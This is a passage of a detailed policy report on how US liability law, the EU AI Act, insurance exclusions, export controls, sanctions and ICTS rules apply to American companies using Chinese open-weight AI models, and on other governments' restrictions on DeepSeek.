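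The knowledge element has changed most. A host that began offering one of Moonshot's models in 2025 could probably say honestly that it knew of no theft, but in 2026 the president's science adviser and the September advisory both accused Moonshot by name. Liability can depend on what a host knows when it uses the secret, so having downloaded the model innocently may not protect a host that later learns of a theft. The accusations don't prove theft, but a letter from Anthropic with account records attached would be much harder for a host to ignore.

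### Bills that would shift liability to deployers

Two Senate bills would make it easier to sue a company that U.S. courts can reach. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025 to create federal product liability rules for AI. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill would count financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim.

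Section 302 matters most for foreign models. If the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach, a claimant could make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others, which includes hosts and, read literally, someone who runs a model at home.

The rule applies to models from every country, but it would affect them very differently. If a customer sued a company that uses Meta's Llama, the company could ask the court to dismiss it from the case because Meta is solvent and can be sued in the US. A company that uses Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably couldn't. The AI LEAD Act would let that company seek reimbursement from Moonshot, but the company would have as much trouble collecting the money as the customer would.

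A company that substantially changes a model in a way its developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected would take on a developer's liability, even if the developer was available. Ordinary retraining might not count, because a developer that publishes weights expects people to adapt them. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could affect the caps in cloud contracts.

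Before making a product available in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an American agent to receive lawsuits. The Attorney General could seek a court order against those that didn't. A company that offers an app there would have to take that threat seriously, but one that only publishes weights might ignore it.

The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. A company could be liable for choosing a model years before the law existed. The bill lists individuals and attorneys general among those who may sue, but not companies, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses.

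By June 2026, the AI LEAD Act had gone no further than referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50. Senator Marsha Blackburn included sections with nearly the same headings, among them the special rule for deployers, in her much longer 2026 bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from other legislators that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones rather than rely on lawsuits.

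### When a European company becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless they are classified under the act as posing systemic risk. A company that only hosts or uses a model does not usually become its provider.

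A company that retrains a model can itself become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold at about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A company that retrains the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold.

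If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full set of safety duties, including testing the model, reporting serious incidents and notifying the Commission.

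A company can also become the provider without retraining the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, as Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission, which wrote them, also enforces these rules.

Companies owe their duties under the AI Act to regulators. People who are harmed would seek compensation mainly under national law and the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured consumer can sue the importer instead. A company that sells a product containing free open-source software can be liable for a defect in that software. The directive covers injury, damage to private property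 and loss of personal data files, but not a business's lost profits.

### Can a host insure the risk?

Companies normally insure against rare, expensive losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that until recently many ordinary business policies covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code.

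That exclusion applies to general liability policies, which usually cover bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A host is more likely to face a claim over stolen data or a failed service, which its cyber or professional liability insurance would normally cover. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion could matter more, because it applies to professional and directors' liability policies and removes cover for almost any use or development of AI.

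It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted these terms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported strong interest in July, but a vice president at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, didn't know how many had adopted them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't address AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found the exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Cyber and property policies may still pay for some AI losses, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

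None of these exclusions depends on where a model came from, so a host that offers Llama has the same gap in its insurance coverage as one that offers Qwen. A guarantee based on a model's origin would create a separate problem, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a company takes on by contract beyond what the law would impose. If a host promised to pay for every breach, even one that wasn't its fault, its insurer might cover only what the host would have owed without the promise.

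Insurers have good reason to be careful, because a single AI error can lead to thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire production run. A flaw in a widely used model could similarly harm many of a host's customers at once, and insurers have little history from which to estimate how often that will happen. Some insurers may charge more instead of excluding the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help a market for this coverage develop.

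### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a host earns $2 million a year, after ordinary costs, from offering a Chinese model. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a breach for which it would owe $50 million. The expected loss is 1 percent of $50 million, or $0.5 million a year, so the host keeps $1.5 million a year on average. If an insurer will cover the whole loss for $0.8 million a year, the host keeps a steady $1.2 million. It makes sense to keep offering the model in either case.

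Without insurance, the average cost is still $0.5 million a year, but the host may decide differently. One $50 million breach would bankrupt a host with $10 million in assets, and the chance of at least one breach in ten years is nearly 10 percent. Its owners might reasonably stop offering the model to protect the rest of the business. A cloud company that earns billions of dollars a year can pay the $50 million, so it can treat the risk as an ordinary yearly cost.

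An unlimited guarantee adds losses that are harder to estimate. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a flaw affects many customers at once and costs $2 billion, the expected cost rises by $2 million to $2.5 million, which is more than the host earns from the model. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost rises by only $0.2 million and hosting is still worthwhile. Nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth, and a cautious host will plan for the higher one.

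Fixed costs are also easier for larger companies to bear. If the host must spend $1 million a year on testing and monitoring before it is willing to give the guarantee, that is half of what it earns from the model. For a competitor that earns $40 million from the same model, it is 2.5 percent.

The effect of liability on small hosts is less predictable because they can go bankrupt. A host with $10 million can't lose more than that, so a $50 million breach has an expected cost to its owners of only $0.1 million a year. Reckless owners might keep hosting the model and leave victims unpaid. The government could prevent this by requiring proof of insurance or funds, as states do with drivers, but then careful small hosts that can't buy insurance would have to leave too. Large cloud companies would have fewer competitors, but they have many other models to sell and might not think this one worth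 the trouble.

### Does liability price the risk or ban the model?

The best argument for liability is that it can separate risky uses from harmless ones. A ban treats a tool that translates menus the same as an agent with access to hospital records. A host liable for harm can keep offering the model for translating menus, but add filters, charge more or refuse when a customer wants to use it with hospital records. The host knows much more than an official about how its customers use the model. Unlike a ban, liability also compensates victims.

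Chinese models could cost somewhat more and still be cheap. Tom's Hardware puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. If insurance doubled DeepSeek's price, it would still cost less than a twentieth as much as Claude Fable 5. The gap with cheaper American models is smaller, so some customers would switch to those, but the customers who benefit most from the Chinese model would pay the higher price.

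The opposing argument is that the 2025 order would not have worked this way. No host can guarantee that software from any country is secure, so a rule that allows hosting only with such a guarantee may allow almost no hosting. Axios reported that sources described the administration's earlier efforts as attempts at "de facto bans", and one said the approaches under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models. A company could also suffer the same breach through an American model and face no extra liability. That difference doesn't reflect measured risk, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models in CAISI's tests.

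The critics are right if the terms are as Axios described them. Liability puts a price on risk only if hosts can estimate what they might owe and reduce it, and an unlimited guarantee based on a developer's nationality gives them little chance to do either. The AI LEAD Act comes closer to meeting those conditions, because a claimant would have to prove that the model was defective or its developer careless, though companies would still bear more risk with a Chinese model than with Llama. Congress could narrow that difference by capping what deployers owe on behalf of an absent developer, or by letting deployers defend themselves with evidence of careful testing. But some of the law's supporters may want it to drive companies away from Chinese models, and either change would make it less effective at that.

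## What do trade lists and supply-chain orders forbid?

A host can choose to risk a lawsuit, but it cannot legally deal with a developer if federal law forbids it. Three federal powers can forbid dealings with a foreign AI developer, and news reports often confuse them with each other and with purchasing rules. On 20 October 2026, for example, China's commerce ministry objected both to the DHS order on DeepSeek and to sanctions that Washington had imposed the day before on five other Chinese firms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) opens with the objection to the DeepSeek order, although that order is a purchasing rule and not a sanction.

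The Entity List controls what people send to a listed company. Financial sanctions forbid nearly all dealings with a blocked company, in both directions. The ICTS rules let the Commerce Department block foreign technology from entering the country. A developer can face one of these measures without the others, and the consequences for someone with a free copy of its model depend greatly on which one applies.

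### The Entity List controls exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, keeps the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2025), so a single department can keep a company on the list for years.

A company can be put on the Entity List without breaking American law. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated in November 2025) explain that the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Distillation could probably meet that test even if no court ruled it theft.

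Exporting to a listed company requires a licence, and BIS most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial. For many listed companies, the requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). That includes most things that are in the United States or come from there, such as advanced chips and ordinary office software.

A listing doesn't prohibit purchases from the listed company, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, BIS explained in its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) that an American could import a Huawei phone and pay Huawei for it, but could not send the phone back to Huawei for repair without a licence. Similarly, an engineer can download a listed developer's weights, but may need a licence to email the developer a private, improved version.

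The source who told Axios about the 2025 proposals said that listing Chinese developers would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That is accurate for the developers' access to American technology. But in an article about banning Chinese models, the natural reading is that American companies would lose access to the models, and listing does not legally have that effect.

### Zhipu's models after its listing

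On 16 January 2025 Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and nine related companies. In the rule, which FR Tracker reproduces, Commerce said it listed them because they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it already had the core technology for large models.

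Americans kept using the weights that Zhipu published after it was listed. Hugging Face and CAISI both ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, although CAISI is part of the department that listed Zhipu. Neither organisation had to send Zhipu anything, so neither needed a licence.

The listing may still have hurt Zhipu. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage business confidence and international cooperation. The listing also made American hardware and software harder for Zhipu to buy. But Commerce already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, so the listing probably added less than it would have for a company elsewhere. If a listing reduces American use of a developer's models, it probably does so by making the next model worse or delaying it. Zhipu still released the highly capable GLM-5.3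 more than a year and a half after it was listed.

### Dealings that need a licence

Hardware is the simplest case. An American company can't ship servers to Zhipu without a licence, and it can't avoid the rule by selling them to a front company. BIS also requires a licence when a listed company is the purchaser or forwarding agent, even if the goods are for someone else.

Technical cooperation is harder to police because much of it happens by email. If a cloud company's engineers rewrite part of the software that runs GLM to make it faster on their machines, and send the unpublished code to Z.ai, they have exported software. Showing the source code to a visiting Z.ai engineer in California may also require a licence, because BIS can treat releasing code or technology to a listed company's employee as a "deemed export". Joint research is allowed if it is fundamental research that the participants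 are free to publish, though the data they start with may still be subject to the regulations.

Whether a hosting contract needs a licence depends on who receives what. An American host that runs GLM's public weights for American customers exports nothing to Z.ai. It is less clear whether a host needs a licence to rent computing power to Z.ai. BIS traditionally treated renting out a computer as a service, not an export, but the government has been narrowing that gap in the controls. In November 2026 it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

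The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further by treating access to a hosted model as an export of the model, a position Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel. If that position stands, an American company might need a licence to let a listed developer use its closed model through an API, even though the company transfers no model files. This would affect a developer that depends on distillation, but not an American who runs the developer's published weights.

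BIS says that a listing does not cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries or parent companies unless they are listed themselves, though exporters should check that goods are not being passed on to the listed company. BIS gave that answer on 10 November 2025, when it suspended for one year a rule that had extended listings to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. A company that deals with an unlisted affiliate should check whether that rule applies again.

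### Published technology is outside the regulations

The export regulations exclude unclassified software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it, so Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights when it put them on Hugging Face. An American may therefore copy the weights or send them abroad, even to Z.ai.

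The exclusion covers only what is public. If a bank retrains GLM-5.2 on its own records and keeps the result private, the regulations apply to the bank's version, though still not to the original weights. The bank would need a licence to send its version to Z.ai for help. It would not need one to publish the same file, but no bank would want to do that. Similarly, reporting a bug in a public post is safer than sending a private message with the bank's code attached.

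Licence terms could affect whether a model counts as published. Some Chinese developers require separate agreements from large commercial users, but these don't obviously limit further distribution, so the models probably still count as published. The case for that would be weaker if a licence let only approved users pass on the weights.

Commerce applied the same principle to model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it. A later rule could drop the exemption, but that would restrict what Americans publish and send abroad. Downloads of Chinese models are imports, which BIS doesn't regulate.

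### Why companies withdraw further than the law requires

BIS answers "Yes" when asked whether an American company may deal with a listed one, but it then warns that a transaction "of any nature" is a red flag and recommends caution. A company lawyer will probably pay more attention to the warning.

The lawyer has good reasons to forbid the model. Civil penalties for export violations can apply to honest mistakes, and engineers who work with an open model often talk to its developers in public forums and private chats. Nobody can check every message for unpublished code, and forbidding the model is easier than explaining to hundreds of programmers which conversations are exports. Banks may also question a payment to a listed company, although BIS says that a listing does not in itself prohibit wire transfers.

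Similarly, after the Huawei listing in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes many of the field's journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The institute had read the listing more broadly than the government did, and it reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied. A start-up that uses GLM may never ask the government for such a clarification.

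Companies may also treat a listing as a sign that more restrictions will follow. Huawei's listing was one of a series of measures that ended with the FCC closing the American market to its new equipment. A company that expects the same for a listed AI developer might switch models early to avoid a rushed change later. The Axios source may have had this kind of withdrawal in mind, and it could be substantial. But the GLM models' continued use in the United States shows that it isn't automatic.

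### The DeepSeek listing that Commerce postponed

DeepSeek came close to joining Zhipu on the list. The interagency committee approved adding it in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration did not publish the listings. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a June 2026 Reuters report that officials were wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

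TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* links the delay to President Trump's visit to China and says Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, which chipmakers need. It also predicts a backlash from American companies that use DeepSeek's cheap models. That prediction makes sense only if the companies expected to lose the models, but the listing itself would not have required them to stop using them.

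The delay extended beyond AI. By June, BIS had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in ten years, according to Ferra.ru's *США отложили внесение китайского ИИ DeepSeek в чёрный список* (2026), a Russian report that cites CNBC. Accusations of distillation over the summer did not end the delay for DeepSeek or its competitors. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had listed no open-weight developer over distillation. Zhou also reports that David Sacks thought companies' own defences against distillation reduced the need for the government to step in. Anthropic had just announced that its defences cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent.

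In November, Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List that officials considered likely to divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). DeepSeek is not among them. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the seven as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Even if that is right, the listing doesn't extend to Alibaba itself.

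DeepSeek appears to have remained off the list at the start of December, more than a year after the committee may have approved adding it. Any such approval still poses some threat. Additions normally take effect without a public comment period, so Commerce could list DeepSeek with very little warning.

### Financial sanctions and the published file

Sanctions are much broader. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can block a foreign company, which freezes any property it has under US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it without OFAC's permission. Most sanctions programmes use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA).

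If OFAC blocked Moonshot, an American host could not pay it, sign a contract with it or provide it with services. Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account, because an account is a service to its holder. A large company that needed a separate commercial agreement to use a Moonshot model could no longer sign one. If Moonshot were only on BIS's Entity List, an American host could still pay it, and Hugging Face could probably keep the account open.

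The legal position of someone who had already downloaded the weights is less clear. OFAC defines property broadly enough to include copyrights and licences, so on a strict reading, an American who runs Moonshot's model under the company's licence could be dealing in blocked property. The user could reply that the licence is free, the copy is complete, and Moonshot gains nothing from its use and can't take the copy back.

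OFAC's August 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, are a partial precedent. OFAC then explained that Americans could still copy the service's open-source code, post it online and teach it, but could not use it to make a prohibited transaction. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the programs at the centre of the case weren't property, because nobody could own, control or change them. Nobody can recall published weights either, but a developer that attaches a licence to its weights is claiming some right over them, so the comparison only partly helps a user.

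### Do weights count as informational materials?

An exemption in IEEPA could protect people who use foreign open-weight models. Congress added it in 1988 and expanded it in 1994. It bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format or means of transmission. The act's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs, artworks and news feeds. Federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

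The argument for exempting weights starts with that wording, which covers any format and gives an open-ended list of examples. A published weights file is a set of numbers that people read, study, compare and write papers about, and downloading one from abroad is importing it. OFAC's regulations generally limit the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, a condition that finished weights easily meet.

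The argument against exempting weights as informational material is that people mostly download them to run them. Every example in the act is something a person reads, watches or listens to, whereas a model performs tasks such as summarising support cases and writing code. OFAC has been reluctant to treat software as informational. Its Iran regulations, for example, do not exempt exports of software subject to the EAR. If courts see weights as a tool rather than as information, the exemption will not help much.

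Neither OFAC nor a court has published a decision on weights. The exemption probably protects a person who downloads the file to study it, and quite possibly one who downloads it to run it, since the act doesn't exclude information for being useful. The exemption is much weaker for a hosted API, which isn't a finished work because the developer produces each answer on demand, and for technical support, which is a service. OFAC also excludes work that substantially alters or enhances informational materials for a blocked party, so an American consultant could not retrain a model for Moonshot. An American company that retrains its own copy for its own use isn't providing Moonshot with a service.

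If weights are informational materials, a buyer could probably pay a blocked developer for an existing model, as a bookshop could pay for a finished book. Paying in advance for the next version would be illegal. Few companies would want to test whether paying for an existing model is legal, and few banks would process the payment.

### The sanctions of October 2026

The five firms that Beijing complained about were on a sanctions list by 19 October 2026, but none is known for an open-weight model that Americans use. The State Department sanctioned them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) of January 2023. The act requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

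A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI systems, Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reports. The US imposed sanctions over the theft on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up Ding founded in 2023; MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm; and three related funds and partnerships. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

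PAIPA lists twelve sanctions, and the president must impose at least five of them on a targeted company. One option is to add the company to the Entity List, but the government chose others here. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks the targets' property, forbids foreign-exchange and banking transactions involving them, limits American loans to them, and bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. OFAC put them on its "Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List" instead of its main list of blocked persons, but this does not weaken the blocking. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

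PAIPA's blocking power has an exception for "the importation of goods". A weights file probably doesn't qualify, because sanctions laws with this exception usually define goods to exclude technical data. But the blocking power comes from IEEPA, so IEEPA's exemption for informational materials very probably applies.

The clearest effect on AI companies is through investment. MiraclePlus funds Chinese technology start-ups, some of which may release models. Under OFAC's usual rule, a company is also blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it. Seed investors normally own much less, so most of these start-ups should not be blocked. But American investors will have to be careful with any deal involving MiraclePlus's shares.

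The sanctions also show that Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat in July had a workable legal basis. The US government first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliated company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner describes the law as appealing when the thief or beneficiary is beyond the reach of American courts. Moonshot fits that description. But Ding copied confidential files, while distillation uses answers sold to the public, which are hard to call trade secrets. In a distillation case, the government would therefore face the same difficulty as an American developer that sued a host.

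### How the ICTS rules work

The ICTS rules are the only one of these powers designed to keep foreign technology out. They rest on an executive order that President Trump signed under IEEPA in May 2019. A review of a company's technology has five stages:

1. Commerce looks for a foreign adversary link. It asks whether a person owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a designated adversary designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. China and Russia are both designated.
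2. It checks that there is a covered transaction. The technology must fall into one of several listed categories, which include AI, and the transaction must involve both American jurisdiction and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
3. It assesses the risk. The transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage to American technology, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.
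4. After consulting other departments, it issues an initial determination. The parties have 30 days to object or propose safeguards.
5. After a second consultation, it issues a final determination that prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it with conditions.

The Kaspersky case followed this pattern. The Russian link was easy to establish because the company has its headquarters in Moscow. The transactions were its U.S. sales of antivirus and cybersecurity software, its updates, and the use of its code in other companies' products. Commerce found that Russia could exploit the software's deep access to customers' computers, use updates to install malicious code, or withhold updates when customers needed them. Commerce issued its initial determination in October 2023, considered Kaspersky's proposed safeguards inadequate, and issued its final determination in June 2024. The final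 determination did not cover training or consulting that was purely informational or educational.

The first two stages would be just as easy with DeepSeek's app, and the risk would be familiar. But if Commerce wanted to prohibit the weights, it would lose its two best arguments from the Kaspersky case, because DeepSeek can neither see the data a local copy handles nor update the copy. Commerce would have to rely on problems in the file itself, such as hidden flaws or the vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI measured in R1-0528, and on the difficulty of finding the model inside other products. It would also have to explain why isolation, testing or other conditions on use could not reduce the risk enough.

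### The draft rules on Chinese open models

Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of technology instead of reviewing each developer. According to Axios, it circulated draft rules of this kind on Chinese open models in the summer of 2025. Commerce never published the drafts, so it isn't known whether they covered downloads, hosting or only certain uses, or how they treated derivative models.

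A rule from January 2025 shows what such a measure might look like. It prohibits certain Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars from model year 2027, but exempts open-source software, defined as software whose human-readable source code is fully available for others to use, change and share. The exemption doesn't apply if a company has modified the software for proprietary purposes and kept the changes private.

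That exclusion might not protect open-weight models if Commerce copied it into a rule on AI. Weights aren't human-readable, and developers often publish them without the training data and code. A company that retrained a Chinese model and kept the result private would have an even weaker claim to the exclusion. Commerce would have to write a new one to exempt open models, but the 2025 drafts were meant to restrict them.

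### Is a free download a transaction?

Kaspersky's customers bought its software from the company or a reseller. Downloading DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face is hardly a transaction in the ordinary sense, because an engineer in Ohio who does so doesn't pay anyone or sign anything, and deals only with an American company.

The ICTS regulations define "transaction" much more broadly, as any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology. Importation includes electronic transmission. The definition also covers continuing activities such as software updates and hosting applications for consumers to download. No payment is required. DeepSeek's upload from China is a transfer, the engineer's download is an acquisition, and running the model is a use.

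The requirement that a foreign party have an interest in the property offers a better defence. DeepSeek's apparent interest is the copyright it claims and licenses to the engineer. But it may have no copyright in the weights, because American law protects works by human authors and training software sets the weights automatically. Commerce could answer that the regulations define a foreign interest broadly and that DeepSeek claims one in its licence. It would probably win that argument for the original weights, but its case would be weaker for an American company's model trained on text that a DeepSeek model generated.

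The engineer can also raise the exemption for informational materials, because the ICTS rules are based on the same act as most sanctions. If weights are informational materials, Commerce can't use these rules to block their import, however great the risk. Commerce would have more freedom to restrict a hosted service from China, which is harder to describe as an import of finished information.

Even if Commerce has the power to prohibit individual downloads, it would have good reason to focus on companies, as it did with Kaspersky. An order on a Chinese model would probably bind download sites, hosts and vendors that build the model into products, because they keep records and are far fewer than users.

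### Four acts under the three powers

The answers below assume that an American is using weights that are already public and that no other rule applies, such as a contract clause or the Pentagon's Section 1260H list.

| Act | Commerce puts the developer on the Entity List | OFAC blocks the developer | Commerce prohibits the model under the ICTS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the weights | Allowed | Probably allowed if weights are informational materials; unsettled | Forbidden if the order covers downloads, unless the exemption applies |
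| Host the model for American customers | Allowed, but sending the developer unpublished code or technology needs a licence | Unsettled for an independent copy; a hosting contract with the developer is forbidden | Probably the main target of an order |
| Fine-tune a copy | Allowed, but sending the private result to the developer needs a licence | Unsettled for the company's own use; doing the work for the developer is forbidden | Forbidden if the order covers use or integration |
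| Pay the developer | Allowed, unless the payment supports an illegal export | Forbidden without permission, with a possible exception for finished informational materials | Forbidden if it is part of a prohibited transaction, such as buying API access |

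## What have governments outside the United States done?

Governments outside the United States have mostly restricted DeepSeek's service, so most have not had to decide whether they can block a weights file. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by 4 April ten countries and territories had taken measures, according to the *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) from NÚKIB, the Czech Republic's cyber security agency.

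| Measure | What it restricts | Legal basis | Does it cover locally run copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, February 2025 | Government systems and devices | Protective Security Policy Framework | Unclear federally; the state of Victoria exempts them |
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Use by public bodies | Rules on products that endanger information security | No stated exemption |
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of data about people in Italy | EU privacy law | No |
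| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Korean privacy law | No |
| Berlin, June 2025 | The app in Apple's and Google's German stores | EU privacy law and the Digital Services Act | No |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Use on devices that connect to critical systems | Cyber Security Act | No, if the copy can't contact DeepSeek's servers |

### Government devices

In Australia, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can issue security directions that the head of every government entity must follow, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The direction of 4 February 2025 required entities to block DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" and remove any they found. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that only agencies with national security or regulatory functions could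 seek an exemption. The 2023 direction on TikTok was looser, because an agency's chief security officer could approve use of the app for any "legitimate business reason". Neither direction applied to private phones.

"Products" could include the weights. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, which follows the federal direction, does not cover open-source language models if the entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken suitable precautions. DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data or all of its training code, so on a strict reading its models fail the first condition. But that reading would leave the exclusion with almost no purpose. A Victorian official can probably run R1 on a state server, while an official at an American civilian agency would need an exception from the DHS order.

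Australia has since moved from separate directions to a standing list. In October 2025, Home Affairs told entities to remove everything on a new Deny List by the end of the month and to act on later additions, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Home Affairs can therefore restrict another developer by adding it to the list.

Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and the premier confirmed the ban three days later. The ban relied on 2019 rules against products that endanger national information security. It extends to public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so it covers more organisations than Australia's. The ministry cited leaks and the transfer of data across borders. These are weak reasons for restricting an isolated copy, but the ministry did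 not announce an exemption for one. Taiwan's legislature later wrote the rule against dangerous products into its cyber security law. In November 2025 the National Security Bureau warned the public about five Chinese AI apps, including those of Alibaba and Tencent.

Belgium banned DeepSeek in federal offices through a circular of 11 September 2025, after federal services had submitted full lists of the AI tools they used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*.

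Four other governments responded more cautiously in early 2025:

- Canada's chief information officer restricted DeepSeek on government mobile devices because of privacy concerns.
- India's finance ministry told staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices. The same week, the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.
- Japan's privacy regulator warned users that DeepSeek stores data in China, under Chinese law.
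- British ministers left the choice to users. The UK has since concentrated on testing, including its joint assessment of Kimi K3.

India's response shows most clearly how a government can distrust the service and still want the model.

### The app and the data it collects

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), questioned DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had withdrawn its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante rejected the last argument in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) because people in Italy could still use the website.

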